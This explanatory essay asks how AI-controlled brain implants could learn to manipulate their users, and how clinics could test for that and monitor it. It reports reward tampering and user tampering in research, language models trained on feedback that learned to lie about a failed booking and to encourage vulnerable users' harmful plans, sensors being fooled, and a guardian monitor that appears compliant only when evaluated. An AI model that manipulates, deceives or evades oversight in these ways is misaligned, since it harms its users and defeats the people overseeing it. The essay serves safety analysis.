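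In a later study, Johansson and colleagues found that people who had received the wrong photograph tended to prefer that face when they chose again. Asking the woman to defend her new life at every clinic appointment could strengthen a preference that began with the implant.

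## Working out what the system is rewarded for

If an implant can change its user's wishes or memories, whether it does so depends heavily on what its developers reward the software for. The implant's model could learn by trial and error to change the woman's judgement, using only the ratings she enters, even if her clinic finds no sign that the manufacturer wants to manipulate her.

### Two ways to earn a higher rating

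The model uses reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. Each round of the loop has five steps:

1. The implant records neural signals, and the model estimates her mood from them.
2. The model chooses a pattern of pulses.
3. The pulses change her condition, and perhaps also the standards, beliefs and memories by which she judges it.
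4. She enters a rating, which becomes the model's reward.
5. The model adjusts its rule for choosing pulses.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such loops mathematically. Let s be her condition before the pulses, a the pulses, and s′ her condition afterwards. Let θ be her "cognitive state", meaning everything that affects how she judges things. Her rating is then

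r = R(s, a, s′; θ)

The pulses can change both her condition and θ, and her next rating depends on the new values of both. Training searches for the rule that maximizes the expected sum of ratings.

Standard reinforcement learning omits θ, so it assumes that the judge never changes. If she can change, pulses can raise the sum either by improving her condition or by moving her into a cognitive state in which she rates the same condition higher. The algorithm receives the same kind of number in both cases and reinforces whichever pulses increase it. It can therefore manipulate her without any intention to do so or any model of her.

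Rewarding the model for a neural signal instead of a rating doesn't remove the problem. If the developers rewarded it for reducing the fast amygdala activity that tracked symptoms in Scangos's patient, the model could learn to deliver pulses that suppress this activity without relieving the depression.

The same question arises with simpler devices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to two consumer headbands, FRENZ and Elemind, that play sounds in response to EEG, like the Philips one. A developer could score the sounds by their effect on the EEG or by how rested the wearer feels in the morning, and different sounds might score best on each measure.

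### Delusion boxes and tampering

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau analysed what a very capable learner would do if it could control its own inputs. They imagined that the learner could program a "delusion box", placed between it and the world, to replace any input from the world. A reinforcement learner would program the box to deliver the maximum reward, 1, at every step.

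It would do so once it was confident enough that the box existed. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will switch by the time its confidence passes 1/(2 − r̄). Expecting more reward without the box can delay the switch but not prevent it. A learner that expects 0.5 will switch by the time it is 67% sure, and one that expects 0.9 by the time it is 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau considered three other learners. One judged from its observations whether it had reached a goal, and would use the box to fake those observations. Another was rewarded for predicting its next observation, and would use the box to make its observations predictable. Only the third, which was rewarded for gaining knowledge, would avoid relying on the box, because the box could teach it nothing about the outside world. That reward would be of little use in the clinic, because an implant rewarded for learning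 as much as possible about its user would experiment on her instead of treating her. The argument also assumes idealised learners with unlimited computing power, so it shows what behaviour the incentive favours but not how soon a real system would develop it.

The example implant can't rewrite her ratings directly, but they pass through her brain, which its pulses can reach. Her brain could therefore serve as the box.

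*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates two ways a learner can corrupt its reward. It can change the rule that turns facts into reward, or it can feed that rule false information. If the woman's ratings rise because the pulses lowered her standard for a good day, the rule has changed. If they rise because she no longer notices that her husband is unhappy, the rule is the same but the information is wrong. Everitt and colleagues count Olds and Milner's rats and Portenoy's patient as real examples of changing the rule. In those cases the electrode was in the learner's own brain. With the implant, the software is the learner, and the woman's brain is part of the mechanism that scores it.

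Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, think that systems which influence their users need a separate category. A recommender system is typically rewarded for clicks, and it can earn more of them by changing the user without altering the code that counts them. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. An implant whose reward is the number a patient types has the same problem, even if the manufacturer protects the code perfectly.

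They also simulated a recommender that offered each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, raising their chance of clicking on their own side's articles to a maximum of 75%.

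With left-wing users, the algorithm learned to spend about the first quarter of the sequence identifying their political side. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and then it collected clicks from users who had become more partisan. With the strongly left-wing user, each right-wing article reduced expected clicks by about 0.3. Once that user reached 75%, each left-wing article brought an extra 0.35 expected clicks, which quickly made up for the loss. The algorithm used similar tactics on every user except the centrist.

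Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the polarising effect into their five simulated users, so the experiment isn't evidence of how much real recommenders polarise people. It does show that an ordinary learning algorithm can find and exploit such an effect if one exists.

Carroll and colleagues give an even simpler example. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points when it shows him the first one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives the system 100 points for each one after that. If the system plans at least three steps ahead, it scores highest by showing him conspiracy theories from the start.

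Making the system plan only one step ahead prevents influence that is rewarded only later, but Carroll and colleagues show that it doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces readers' trust in the site later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. An implant scored only on the hour after each pulse would get no reward for slowly lowering the woman's standards, but it could still learn to produce a brief high that left her worse off the next day.

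### Language models that learned to please

Language models have already learned to manipulate simulated users in experiments that rewarded the models for the users' approval. The models influenced these users only through text, not through direct neural access.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model to give more replies like the highly rated ones, and repeated this over several rounds.

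Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, the model learned to encourage them. In another task it had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave it low ratings for admitting the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

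In those tests, every user rewarded the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy conversations with only 2% of users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If a shared model did something similar with 1,000 implant patients, 20 might have blunted standards while 980 felt 2 points better. The average gain in wellbeing would still look excellent, at 1.96 points.

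The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety training, even at up to 75% of the data, did little to change the behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task it stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect. Anyone training an implant's software against a guardian model, a second AI that checks its actions, should expect similar evasions.

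When the researchers had the trained model reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a model's own explanation as evidence that it is acting in a patient's interest.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers designed the users to reward bad behaviour, so it doesn't show how many real users would do so. Williams and colleagues cite another 2024 experiment, by Wen and others, in which training on feedback led models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct, though with much lower stakes.

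Language models could also learn manipulation by imitation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that their training data include novels full of it. Imitation alone doesn't explain these results, because the behaviour increased as the researchers rewarded it. But the earlier training gave the model a repertoire of manipulative behaviour that an implant's controller would lack. The controller would have to find pulses that lower a person's standards, and nobody knows whether any exist within the range a clinic would allow.

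### The mood implant, with numbers

Suppose such pulses do exist, and the woman's implant can either treat the cause of her low mood or lower her standards. Treatment raises both her wellbeing and her reported mood by 2 points. Lowering her standards raises her reported mood by 3 points but leaves her wellbeing unchanged. A model rewarded for her reported mood will learn to lower her standards.

The developers could try to prevent this by subtracting a penalty for changing her preferences. Micah Carroll and other researchers proposed penalising such shifts in recommender systems in 2022. If d is the size of the shift and λ (lambda) the weight of the penalty, the model's score becomes

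score = reported gain − λd

If treatment shifts her preferences by 0.5 and blunting shifts them by 2, treatment scores 2 − 0.5λ and blunting scores 3 − 2λ. Treatment therefore scores higher when λ exceeds 2/3.

| | Treat the cause | Blunt her standards | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in wellbeing | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in reported mood | +2 | +3 | 0 |
| Shift in preferences | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
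| Score with no penalty | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Score with λ = 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Score with λ = 5 | −0.5 | −7 | 0 |

A weight of 1 prevents blunting only while treatment is available. If the implant can't treat the cause in this patient, the model will choose blunting over doing nothing unless λ is above 1.5. If λ is above 4, the model will do nothing even when it could treat her. The developers would have to find a weight between 1.5 and 4 without seeing the first row of the table, because the model's data include her reports but not her wellbeing.

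They would also have to measure the shift. If they used a questionnaire that she filled in while the implant was running, the model could lower the penalty by changing her answers.

A more basic objection is that good treatment of depression also changes preferences, since it is meant to restore an interest in life. If successful treatment shifted the woman's preferences by 2 instead of 0.5, it would score 2 − 2λ against 3 − 2λ for blunting, so it would score lower whatever the weight λ. If recovery changed her more than blunting did, the penalty would widen that gap. Lower standards are not always a loss either, since a perfectionist who learns to be satisfied with a decent day may be much better off. Developers can tell little from the size of a change about whether it is good, so they need another way to decide which changes to penalise.

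### Whose preferences should set the reward?

The developers could score every outcome by the preferences the woman had before surgery. A day she would have rated 4 before the surgery would still count as a 4, however pleased she is with it now, so the model could not raise its reward just by lowering her standards.

But this answer lets her illness keep influencing what the system is rewarded for. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, values at the start. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them by himself. Serving earlier preferences can also leave a person with a life they hate. In another of their examples, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who dislikes the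 life, yet his original preferences imply that it should keep him a poet.

A variation is to use the preferences she would have developed without the implant. This allows for normal change, but someone with long-standing depression may want to escape the life she would have without treatment.

A user's later preferences are informed by experience, but rewarding the model for satisfying them gives it the most freedom to change her. Carroll and colleagues call this objective a "carte blanche" for influence because the judgements she made along the way no longer count. If the implant leaves her satisfied with very little, she will still rate the outcome highly at the end.

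The remaining answer is to penalize only the changes that she did not approve in advance. Before surgery, she could write that she hopes to want company again and would accept some loss of drive, but that she does not want to stop caring about teaching. If treatment and blunting each shifted her preferences by 2, and she had approved all of the shift from treatment and none of the shift from blunting, treatment would score 2 and blunting 3 − 2λ. Treatment would then score higher whenever λ exceeded 1/2.

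Her list will be incomplete, and someone has to decide whether a given change falls under it. A manufacturer could also write a consent form so broad that it covers almost anything. Carroll and colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which the system may act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction in every cognitive state she could reach. That protects all her possible selves, but it would block treatment if she thought it worse than nothing in even one of those states.

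For this implant, approval in advance is the best of the three answers because it depends on the kind of change and not just its size or timing. She should be able to revise the list with her clinic as she recovers. The software should not revise it automatically from her ratings, because that would bring back the original problem.

The model also shouldn't gain by keeping the woman from revising its reward. Everitt and colleagues show that whether a system would gain depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that a new reward would change its later actions, it has an incentive to protect the old one. If it plans as though the present reward would always apply, that incentive disappears under certain assumptions, one of which is that the reward function can't itself affect the world. That assumption fails if the reward depends on the woman's current standards, because those also influence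 how she spends her day. It is more plausible if the reward depends on a written list that only the clinic can change.

### Questions for the developer

About the reward:

- What exact number does the model maximise, and over what period? "Patient wellbeing" is not an answer, because a program can't maximise it without some measure.
- Which parts of that number can the stimulation itself change? Her ratings and her neural signals both qualify. A count of how often she sees her friends is harder to fake, although even that depends partly on what she wants.
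- Does the model earn more if she keeps the implant switched on, or if she uses the app more? Either could reward it for making her dependent, whether or not the company meant to profit from this.
- How would the model score a patient whose ratings rose while her life stayed the same? The developer should be able to run this case and show the result.

About the data:

- Did the ratings used in training come from people who were receiving stimulation at the time? If so, the pulses may already have influenced the standard that the model learned.
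- What happened to each patient, including those who left the trial? Averages could hide a small group that the model treats differently.
- Can an independent assessor examine the model's behaviour on the cases it trained on? Williams and colleagues found that general tests for flattery and toxicity often missed the harmful behaviour, which appeared only in response to particular users.

About updates:

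- Does the model keep learning after surgery, and from this patient alone or from everyone? Williams and colleagues expect models adapted to individual users to make targeted manipulation worse.
- Who can change the reward or the list of approved changes, and does the patient have to agree first?
- Before each update, does the developer compare the old and new versions on the same recorded signals? If the new version chooses different pulses, the clinic needs to know what the developer expects them to do to her, and which measurement would reveal that the prediction was wrong.

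## Testing whether a person has been changed

A developer's answers can show that an implant's model would gain by changing the woman, but not whether it has changed her. Her clinic can compare her with a record from before surgery, which may reveal lasting changes but not their cause. It can also compare weeks with the current on and weeks with it off, which shows the current's effects but misses any that persist without it. The clinic therefore needs both comparisons. General guidance won't supply the procedure, as Robertson and colleagues note that critics find ethics frameworks for neurotechnology too vague to put into practice.

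### The baseline record

A baseline record describes a person's values, preferences and perceptions before the system could affect them. The woman's record should contain:

- Values, in the form of trade-offs. Most people say that family, work and health all matter, so the clinic should ask what she would give up for what, such as how much drive for how much relief.
- Preferences, in the form of choices. She might choose between several ways of spending a free Saturday. The clinic should keep the choices as well as her reasons, because choice blindness shows how easily people explain choices they never made.
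- Perceptual thresholds, such as how much of a smile a face needs before she calls it happy.
- Written goals with dates, such as applying for a teaching post by September.
- Changes she would welcome and changes she would reject.

Only she can write the last item, because in psychiatry a change in emotions or behaviour may be the aim rather than a side effect, as Pugh points out in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (2020). Her list will also have gaps. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues warn in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* that AI-driven devices may interfere with the mind in ways nobody foresaw. The clinic could therefore record her talking freely about her marriage, her work and an ordinary week, to check later for changes that nobody thought to list.

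Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, took baseline measurements one to three days before surgery. That timing is fine for measuring symptoms, but it's a poor time to ask someone what she wants from life. The woman should go through her record several times in the weeks before surgery, so that the clinic learns how much her answers vary without an implant. If her wish to return to teaching already moves between 5 and 7 out of 10, a 5 after surgery is little evidence that the implant changed her. She should also mark the answers that she thinks come from her depression.

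### Choosing measures and witnesses

No single score measures everything an implant could change. Wang and Zhang's team stimulated the brains of 26 people in Shanghai with treatment-resistant depression. Their scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.1 points on average, but the improvement on a scale of the ability to feel pleasure was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A clinic that used only the depression scale could not tell whether a patient was enjoying life more.

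Perceptual tests with known answers do not depend on a person's opinion of herself. Salzman, Britten and Newsome could tell that current had biased their monkeys' judgement because they knew which way the dots were really moving. The clinic could do the same with computer-generated faces. Suppose that before surgery it shows the woman 100 slightly happy faces and 100 slightly unhappy ones, and she calls 80 of the happy faces and 20 of the unhappy ones happy. Six months later the numbers are 90 and 40. She now calls 130 faces happy instead of 100, but a clinic that looked only at her accuracy would miss most of the change, because her accuracy has fallen only from 80% to 75%.

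Depression trials already include other scored tests. Raymaekers, Luyten and colleagues (*Deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder*, 2017) gave seven patients neuropsychological tests before surgery and at the end of each later phase. Scores seemed to improve with stimulation, though the group was too small for statistical analysis. Such tests can detect mental decline, but someone whose standards had dropped could still do well on them.

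Agency questionnaires cover more of what symptom scales leave out. In *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency*, Schönau, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) turn their four dimensions of agency into a 13-prompt interview outline. Two of the prompts are about whether living with the device has changed how the patient sees herself and whether she feels able to shape the person she wants to be. The outline draws on fictional cases, and Schönau and colleagues say that researchers will have to adapt it to each device and group of patients. It would need a lot of adaptation for a mood implant, because the prompts about control are about movements. Walton (2021) also observes, in *The Development of Self-Trust in DBS Patients*, that the discussion of trust covers only sensory feedback for users of brain-computer interfaces.

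Patients' answers can also mislead. Richter warns that a patient may take "autonomy" to mean independence while the researcher means self-determination. He cites a case that one philosopher took to be about authenticity and another took to be about autonomy. Asking patients for a recent example after each answer would reduce the guesswork.

Gilbert, Brown and colleagues reported in *An Instrument to Capture the Phenomenology of Implantable Brain Device Use* (2019) that there was still no accepted standard tool for recording what life with an implant is like. One candidate is the Agency Assessment Tool, which its developers describe in Dartmouth's *NIH BRAIN Meeting Poster 2022* (2022). Mayo Clinic's *Agency In Deep Brain Stimulation Patients* describes a study that gives the tool to people with Parkinson's disease before and after surgery. The Dartmouth poster notes that illness can change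 agency as well as treatment can, so a before-and-after difference doesn't by itself show that the device caused it.

Schönau's interview includes a question about whether other people have noticed changes in the patient, but it is better to ask those people directly, since they sometimes notice what the patient misses. The woman could name her husband, a friend and a former colleague, and the clinic could interview each separately before surgery and at later checks. The interviewer should ask about events, such as when she last phoned, before asking whether she seems different. Many published interview studies are small. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, a review, lists several with 8 to 39 participants. Studies of that size can help interviewers decide what to ask about, but they provide little evidence of how common a change is.

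The clinic must keep all these results out of the implant's reward, or the model could learn to improve them instead of her life.

### On weeks and off weeks

In a blinded on-off test, the device runs normally in some periods and delivers no current in others, and neither the patient nor the people assessing her know when it is on. Six of Raymaekers's patients had one week of each in random order. Their depression scores averaged 21.5 with the current off and 11.5 with it on, where a lower score is better. The difference was large but narrowly missed statistical significance because there were few patients and their responses varied.

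The person who holds the schedule of on and off weeks should not meet the patient. In *White matter tracts associated with iTBS-induced heart rate deceleration and treatment response*, a trial of magnetic stimulation for depression, the investigator who managed the random order had no direct contact with participants. The woman's witnesses shouldn't know the order either. She has to agree to the test in advance, including the weeks when the implant is off. The clinic should also stop the implant's model from learning during the test, since otherwise the treatment she gets in the "on" weeks could change between the first week and the eleventh.

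Many studies lack this kind of comparison. The meta-analysis *Deep Brain Stimulation Is Effective for Treatment-Resistant Depression* considered 26 studies and excluded 13 because they did not compare active with sham stimulation, in which the patient receives no current. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, *The effects of deep-brain non-stimulation in severe obsessive-compulsive disorder* could pool only four trials, with 49 patients in total.

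### How many pairs of weeks?

A trial compares averages across patients, but the clinic wants to know about one woman, so it has to repeat the comparison on her. Suppose the clinic plans six pairs of weeks, with the device on for one week in each pair and off for the other, and tosses a coin before each pair to decide the order. After each pair, it records in which week she did more towards returning to teaching.

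If the current has no effect and there are no ties, each pair is equally likely to favour on or off. Six pairs then have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely outcomes. All six favour on in one outcome and off in another, so the chance that they all agree is 2/64, or about 3%. With five pairs it is 2/32, or about 6%. Six is therefore the smallest number of pairs that can give a significant result in either direction at the usual 5% level.

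Requiring agreement in all six pairs will often miss a real effect. The last column below applies if the current does affect her and each pair has an 80% chance of showing it.

| Result that counts as a change | Chance if there is no effect | Chance if the effect is real |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 of 5 pairs agree | 6% | 33% |
| All 6 of 6 agree | 3% | 26% |
| At least 5 of 6 agree | 22% | 66% |
| At least 10 of 12 agree | 4% | 56% |

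A split result after six pairs is weak evidence that the implant is harmless. Twelve pairs would give much stronger evidence, but they take 24 weeks, half of them without treatment.

The clinic also has to name its main measure in advance. If it tracked ten unrelated measures, there would be about a 27% chance that at least one would agree in all six pairs by luck.

### Deciding beforehand when to stop

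Before the first week, the clinic should write down which results would require ending the test and which would require switching off the implant. Otherwise the people who chose the treatment may find reasons to continue. Raymaekers and colleagues set such a rule for a second comparison with two-month periods. If a patient's mood became worse than before surgery, or if patient and psychiatrist agreed that the suffering was too great, the team could move the patient to the next period without revealing its setting. Two of the five patients had only four weeks without current because their depression had become severe.

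A depression score should not be the only trigger for ending a test period. Two of the seven patients died by suicide in the years after the trial's blinded phases, and one of them had scored 56% better at a late assessment than before surgery. During a test like this, the clinic should ask the woman directly about suicidal thoughts and let her or her psychiatrist end any period at once.

The other triggers can come from her list of unwelcome changes. For example, if she does less towards teaching in the on week of all six pairs, the clinic might stop the current pattern of stimulation until she has seen the results and decided what to do. The rule should also cover a near miss, such as five pairs out of six. If the clinic adds pairs until the answer looks clear, false alarms become more likely than the table shows.

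### How the test can fail

The woman may be able to tell when the current is on. In Raymaekers's first comparison, five of six patients guessed correctly, and in the second, four of five did. The researchers attributed the later guesses to changes in symptoms and to mild side effects that patients recognised from earlier, unblinded sessions. After every week, the clinic should ask her whether she thinks the current was on, and why. If she noticed a tingling, her expectations may explain the result, but if she guessed "on" because she felt better, the treatment may have worked. Expectation doesn't always produce improvement, since one patient who knew the current was on became more depressed.

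Some effects outlast the off period. If an effect halves every week after the current stops, an average of 72% of it remains during a one-week off period, so the test shows at most 28% of its true size. If the patient's answers keep drifting throughout each off week, that is a warning sign. The clinic can then lengthen the periods or ignore the first days of each, but patients may not tolerate long off periods. Raymaekers and colleagues had learned from earlier trials with six-month periods that many patients might refuse or drop out. Changes that last for months, as trained perception can, will show up only in comparison with the baseline record.

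If the difference between on and off shrinks from the first pair to the sixth, her brain may be adapting to the current. She could also come to depend on it. Suppose her mood was 4 before surgery and is now 5 with the current on and 2 with it off. The on-off difference is 3 points, but she is only 1 point better off than before surgery. Raymaekers's patients showed no such rebound on average, since their off score of 21.5 was still lower, and so better, than their average of 24.9 before surgery.

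Depression fluctuates on its own, and the operation can affect it too. In Raymaekers's trial, the average depression score dropped from 24.9 to 14.4 before the implant was switched on, then climbed back to 22.3 within two to four weeks. A clinic that activated the implant immediately would have credited it with that early improvement. *Structural-Functional Correlates of Response to Pedunculopontine Stimulation in a Randomized Clinical Trial* describes a Parkinson's trial in which the researchers waited two months after surgery for this reason. Later fluctuations should occur in both on and off weeks, and the coin tosses keep them from consistently favouring either.

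Finally, the woman's standards may change along with her mood. To check, the clinic could have her rate ten written descriptions of other people's days before surgery and again later. If her average rating rises from 4 to 6, up to 2 points of any rise in her own ratings may come from using the scale differently. Recovery from depression could also make an ordinary day look better, so this change wouldn't prove that the implant had blunted her standards.

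### When she and her witnesses disagree

Schönau and colleagues point out that a person and those around her may disagree about whether she has changed. She may start acting impulsively without noticing, or feel unlike herself although her family sees no difference. Schönau and colleagues add that outside measures can also be faulty. The family of Cora, one of their fictional patients, hopes that stimulation will bring back the Cora they remember. Relatives with that hope might describe her as damaged if she turned out differently.

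The on-off weeks help here, because the clinic can check whose reports follow the current without first deciding whom to believe.

| Pattern | What the clinic should check |
|---|---|
| Her reports follow the current, but her witnesses' do not | Has something changed that only she can feel, or did she detect the stimulation? |
| Her witnesses' reports follow the current, but hers do not | Is she missing a change in her behaviour, or did something reveal the schedule to them? |
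| Both follow it, in opposite directions | Are they describing different things? She may feel calmer with her husband while he finds her distant. |
| Neither follows it, but both differ from the baseline | Is this a lasting effect, a change in her illness or an ordinary change in her life? |

The next step is to find a fact on which the two accounts differ. Suppose her husband says she has lost interest in her friends, and she says she now prefers fewer, longer visits. Visits would be less frequent in either case, so counting them can't show which account is right. The clinic should instead ask how long the visits last and who arranges them, then ask the friends the same questions.

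### Whether a change is a loss

Suppose that in all six pairs the woman does less towards teaching when the current is on, her witnesses notice it, and nobody guesses the schedule. The clinic would then have good evidence that stimulation weakens her pursuit of teaching. But her behaviour could look the same whether she had lost an ambition that gave her life direction or shed a demand on herself that fed her depression.

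Better instruments would not remove this difficulty. *DBS and Autonomy* (Zuk and Lázaro-Muñoz, 2019) responds to calls for more sophisticated measures by asking what theory can contribute alongside them. The theories disagree about this case. Frankfurt would consider whether she approves of the change, Mele what she arranged beforehand, and a hedonist only how her life feels. If she had listed a loss of interest in teaching among the changes she would reject, the clinic would have a strong reason to treat it as a loss. But she wrote that list while depressed and may now want to revise it.

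## Watching the system without relying on the person it affects

An on-off test covers a few weeks and still depends on what the woman and her witnesses notice. For the rest of the year, her implant may deliver hundreds of pulses a day that nobody observes. To monitor it, her clinic needs records that don't rely on her account, and reviewers whose judgement the implant can't influence.

The woman can't easily do this herself. Someone who types a wrong letter sees it on the screen at once. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that users of brain interfaces have no such check, a problem they call verification asymmetry, and they give three reasons. The system only estimates what a signal means, and the user can't see whether the estimate is correct. It acts within milliseconds, too fast for the user to object or take the action back. It may also use signals the user is unaware of, such as the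 activity that precedes a decision to move. An app could show the woman the implant's estimate of her mood, but she would be comparing it with a mood that the pulses may already have changed.

### When a system can reach its own sensors

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an AI safety paper, describes a general version of this problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted picture people rate highest. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond but leave the camera showing a diamond, and people would rate those pictures as highly as pictures from sequences that keep the diamond safe.

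The woman with the implant is both the diamond and the camera, because she is the one to be protected and her reports are the evidence that she is safe. Christiano and colleagues touch on such a case in their list of ways a picture of happy people could mislead, which includes tiny computers controlling some of the people's neurons.

Extra cameras help because a misleading plan must then produce misleading footage on all of them. Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but would not rely on them alone, because a sufficiently capable system might still defeat them. They also think it dangerous to need ever more sensors as protection against one's own AI. They would rather train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions using what the model has already inferred, such as whether the camera still shows the real room.

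But people can mark the reporter's answers only in cases they understand. An honest reporter gets those cases right, but so does one that has learned to predict what people would conclude from the picture. The two give different answers only when the picture fools people, which is when an honest answer matters most. If people make mistakes in their marking, training favours the second reporter, because it copies the mistakes. A reporter trained on the woman's own ratings would have this problem, because if the pulses had lowered her standards, it would learn to repeat her ratings.

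*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, describes the core difficulty as translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The implant may have no such model. The vault's AI predicts events in detail, so some part of it must represent the theft, but the implant may have learned only that certain pulses precede high ratings. It might contain no information about her standards for a reporter to extract, so her clinic would have to rely on outside records.

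### Records that the model cannot change

The most important record is a log of every pulse's time, place, strength and width. A separate circuit should measure the current that reaches the electrodes and store the log in memory that the model can't write to. Logging the software's commands isn't enough, because a bug or a damaged wire can make the current differ from the command. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want to extend this isolation to the chips themselves, since a device may combine parts from several suppliers.

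To make later edits visible, each entry can carry a short code computed from that entry and the code before it:

cₙ = H(entryₙ, cₙ₋₁)

H is a function whose result changes completely if anything in its input changes. If someone edits entry 50, its code no longer matches it, and correcting that code changes every later one. The clinic can detect the edit by keeping its own copy of the latest code.

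The equivalent record for a headset pairs the picture the wearer saw with one from a camera that the headset's software doesn't control. Headsets can legitimately add objects, so each app would have to declare what it adds, hides or alters, and a program would flag any other difference. It would have flagged the waste bin that Wang and colleagues disguised as a flower pot. Sound from a microphone could be compared in the same way to detect altered speech. Neither the camera nor the microphone would help if stimulation made the woman's husband look friendlier to her, because nothing outside her head would have changed. The clinic would need perceptual tests for that, although a recording could still document a quarrel that she later forgot.

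The part of the implant that measures the patient's mood and the part that stimulates her brain should come from different makers. If a single decoder both sets the pulses and measures their success, the same error can cause a bad pulse and hide its effect. A second decoder should be trained on recordings made before stimulation began, so that the pulses can't influence its training. Its calibration will gradually become outdated, but recalibrating it with her current mood ratings would make it depend on her judgement again.

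The model's rule for choosing pulses should also stay fixed between reviews. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay on MIT's website, warns that a controller that keeps updating itself could drift unnoticed from the behaviour its makers validated. The model can keep collecting data, but its rule should change only in numbered versions that someone has checked. An engineer can then feed recorded signals to the same version and see whether it chooses the same pulses. If part of the model runs on the company's servers, the version number has to cover that part too. Keeping the rule fixed between reviews does make the implant adapt more slowly.

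The essay proposes letting the model adjust stimulation within an approved range of voltages, frequencies and pulse widths, with a clinical review required whenever it goes outside that range. These limits help protect the tissue, but pulses well within them could still lower the woman's standards.

The people who read these records should not have the same implant or work for its manufacturer. Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar separation for their AI, in which the people who judge a possible future are not the people living in it. Otherwise, the AI could improve a future's score by making those people easier to satisfy. A reviewer without an implant can establish what happened to the woman more reliably than whether it was good for her.

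Christiano and colleagues don't expect their reporter to detect subtle manipulation. They tentatively suggest comparing many futures that looked equally acceptable beforehand. Suppose someone watches one of many possible advertisements and five years later devotes himself to making paperclips. If almost every version of him who saw a different advertisement would dislike that outcome, his approval of it counts for little.

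A clinic could make a rough version of this comparison across patients. If 20 patterns of stimulation looked equally good in advance, and patients lost interest in their work on only one of them, the clinic would have reason to examine that pattern more closely, even if those patients were content. But that pattern could also be the only one that works. Christiano and colleagues see the same weakness in their own idea. If most mixtures of gases slowly drove people mad, normal air would be the exception, and agreement among the other mixtures would not show that they were safe.

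### The guardian model

Human reviewers are far too slow to check each action before the implant takes it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would therefore give this job to a guardian model, which could block or redirect any action or data transfer that the implant's own model proposed. It would enforce fiduciary duties, which the law places on people such as doctors and lawyers because their clients depend on them and can't easily check their work. There are three:

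- Loyalty means putting the user's interests ahead of the company's and telling her about conflicts between them. The guardian could reject an update that made the woman use the app more for the manufacturer's benefit.
- Care covers competent design, testing and monitoring, as well as support for the user's own informed decisions. The guardian could withhold a pulse when the mood estimate was mostly guesswork.
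- Confidentiality means exposing as little brain data as possible and sharing it only with consent. The guardian could stop the implant from sending her recordings to an insurer.

Experts in ethics, medicine and law would train the guardian by scoring its decisions in simulated cases. It could also learn from how doctors and lawyers handle sensitive information. A written set of principles would be a check on both methods. This idea is borrowed from Constitutional AI, a method the AI company Anthropic uses to train models using written principles.

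Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose the guardian but report no test of it on an implant. It may be too slow for adaptive stimulators, which, according to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, make decisions in under 10 milliseconds with models kept small to save power. Ruiz-Mateos Serrano and colleagues note that computing load already keeps learning controllers rare in people, and a guardian would add to that load. It would be more practical for a simple circuit to enforce fixed limits on every pulse while the guardian checked new versions, data transfers and daily totals.

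The two models may also make the same mistakes. The chance that a harmful version gets through is

P(harmful version) × P(guardian approves it, given that it is harmful)

If 1% of proposed versions are harmful and the guardian approves 5% of those, 1 in 2,000 proposals will be both harmful and approved. But if both models learned from the ratings of patients whose standards had dropped, the guardian might approve 80% of the harmful versions, which would raise the rate to 1 in 125. Testing the guardian on harmful examples written by experts could miss this, because the experts' examples might not contain the error that the two models share.

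Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a guardian might learn to appear compliant during evaluation while pursuing a different goal once deployed. They propose adversarial testing and monitoring for gradual changes in what the guardian blocks. For the most sensitive rules, they suggest formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program can't break a rule. This suits a rule such as "never send raw recordings outside the device", but not "act in her best interest", because nobody can state that rule precisely enough to prove anything about it.

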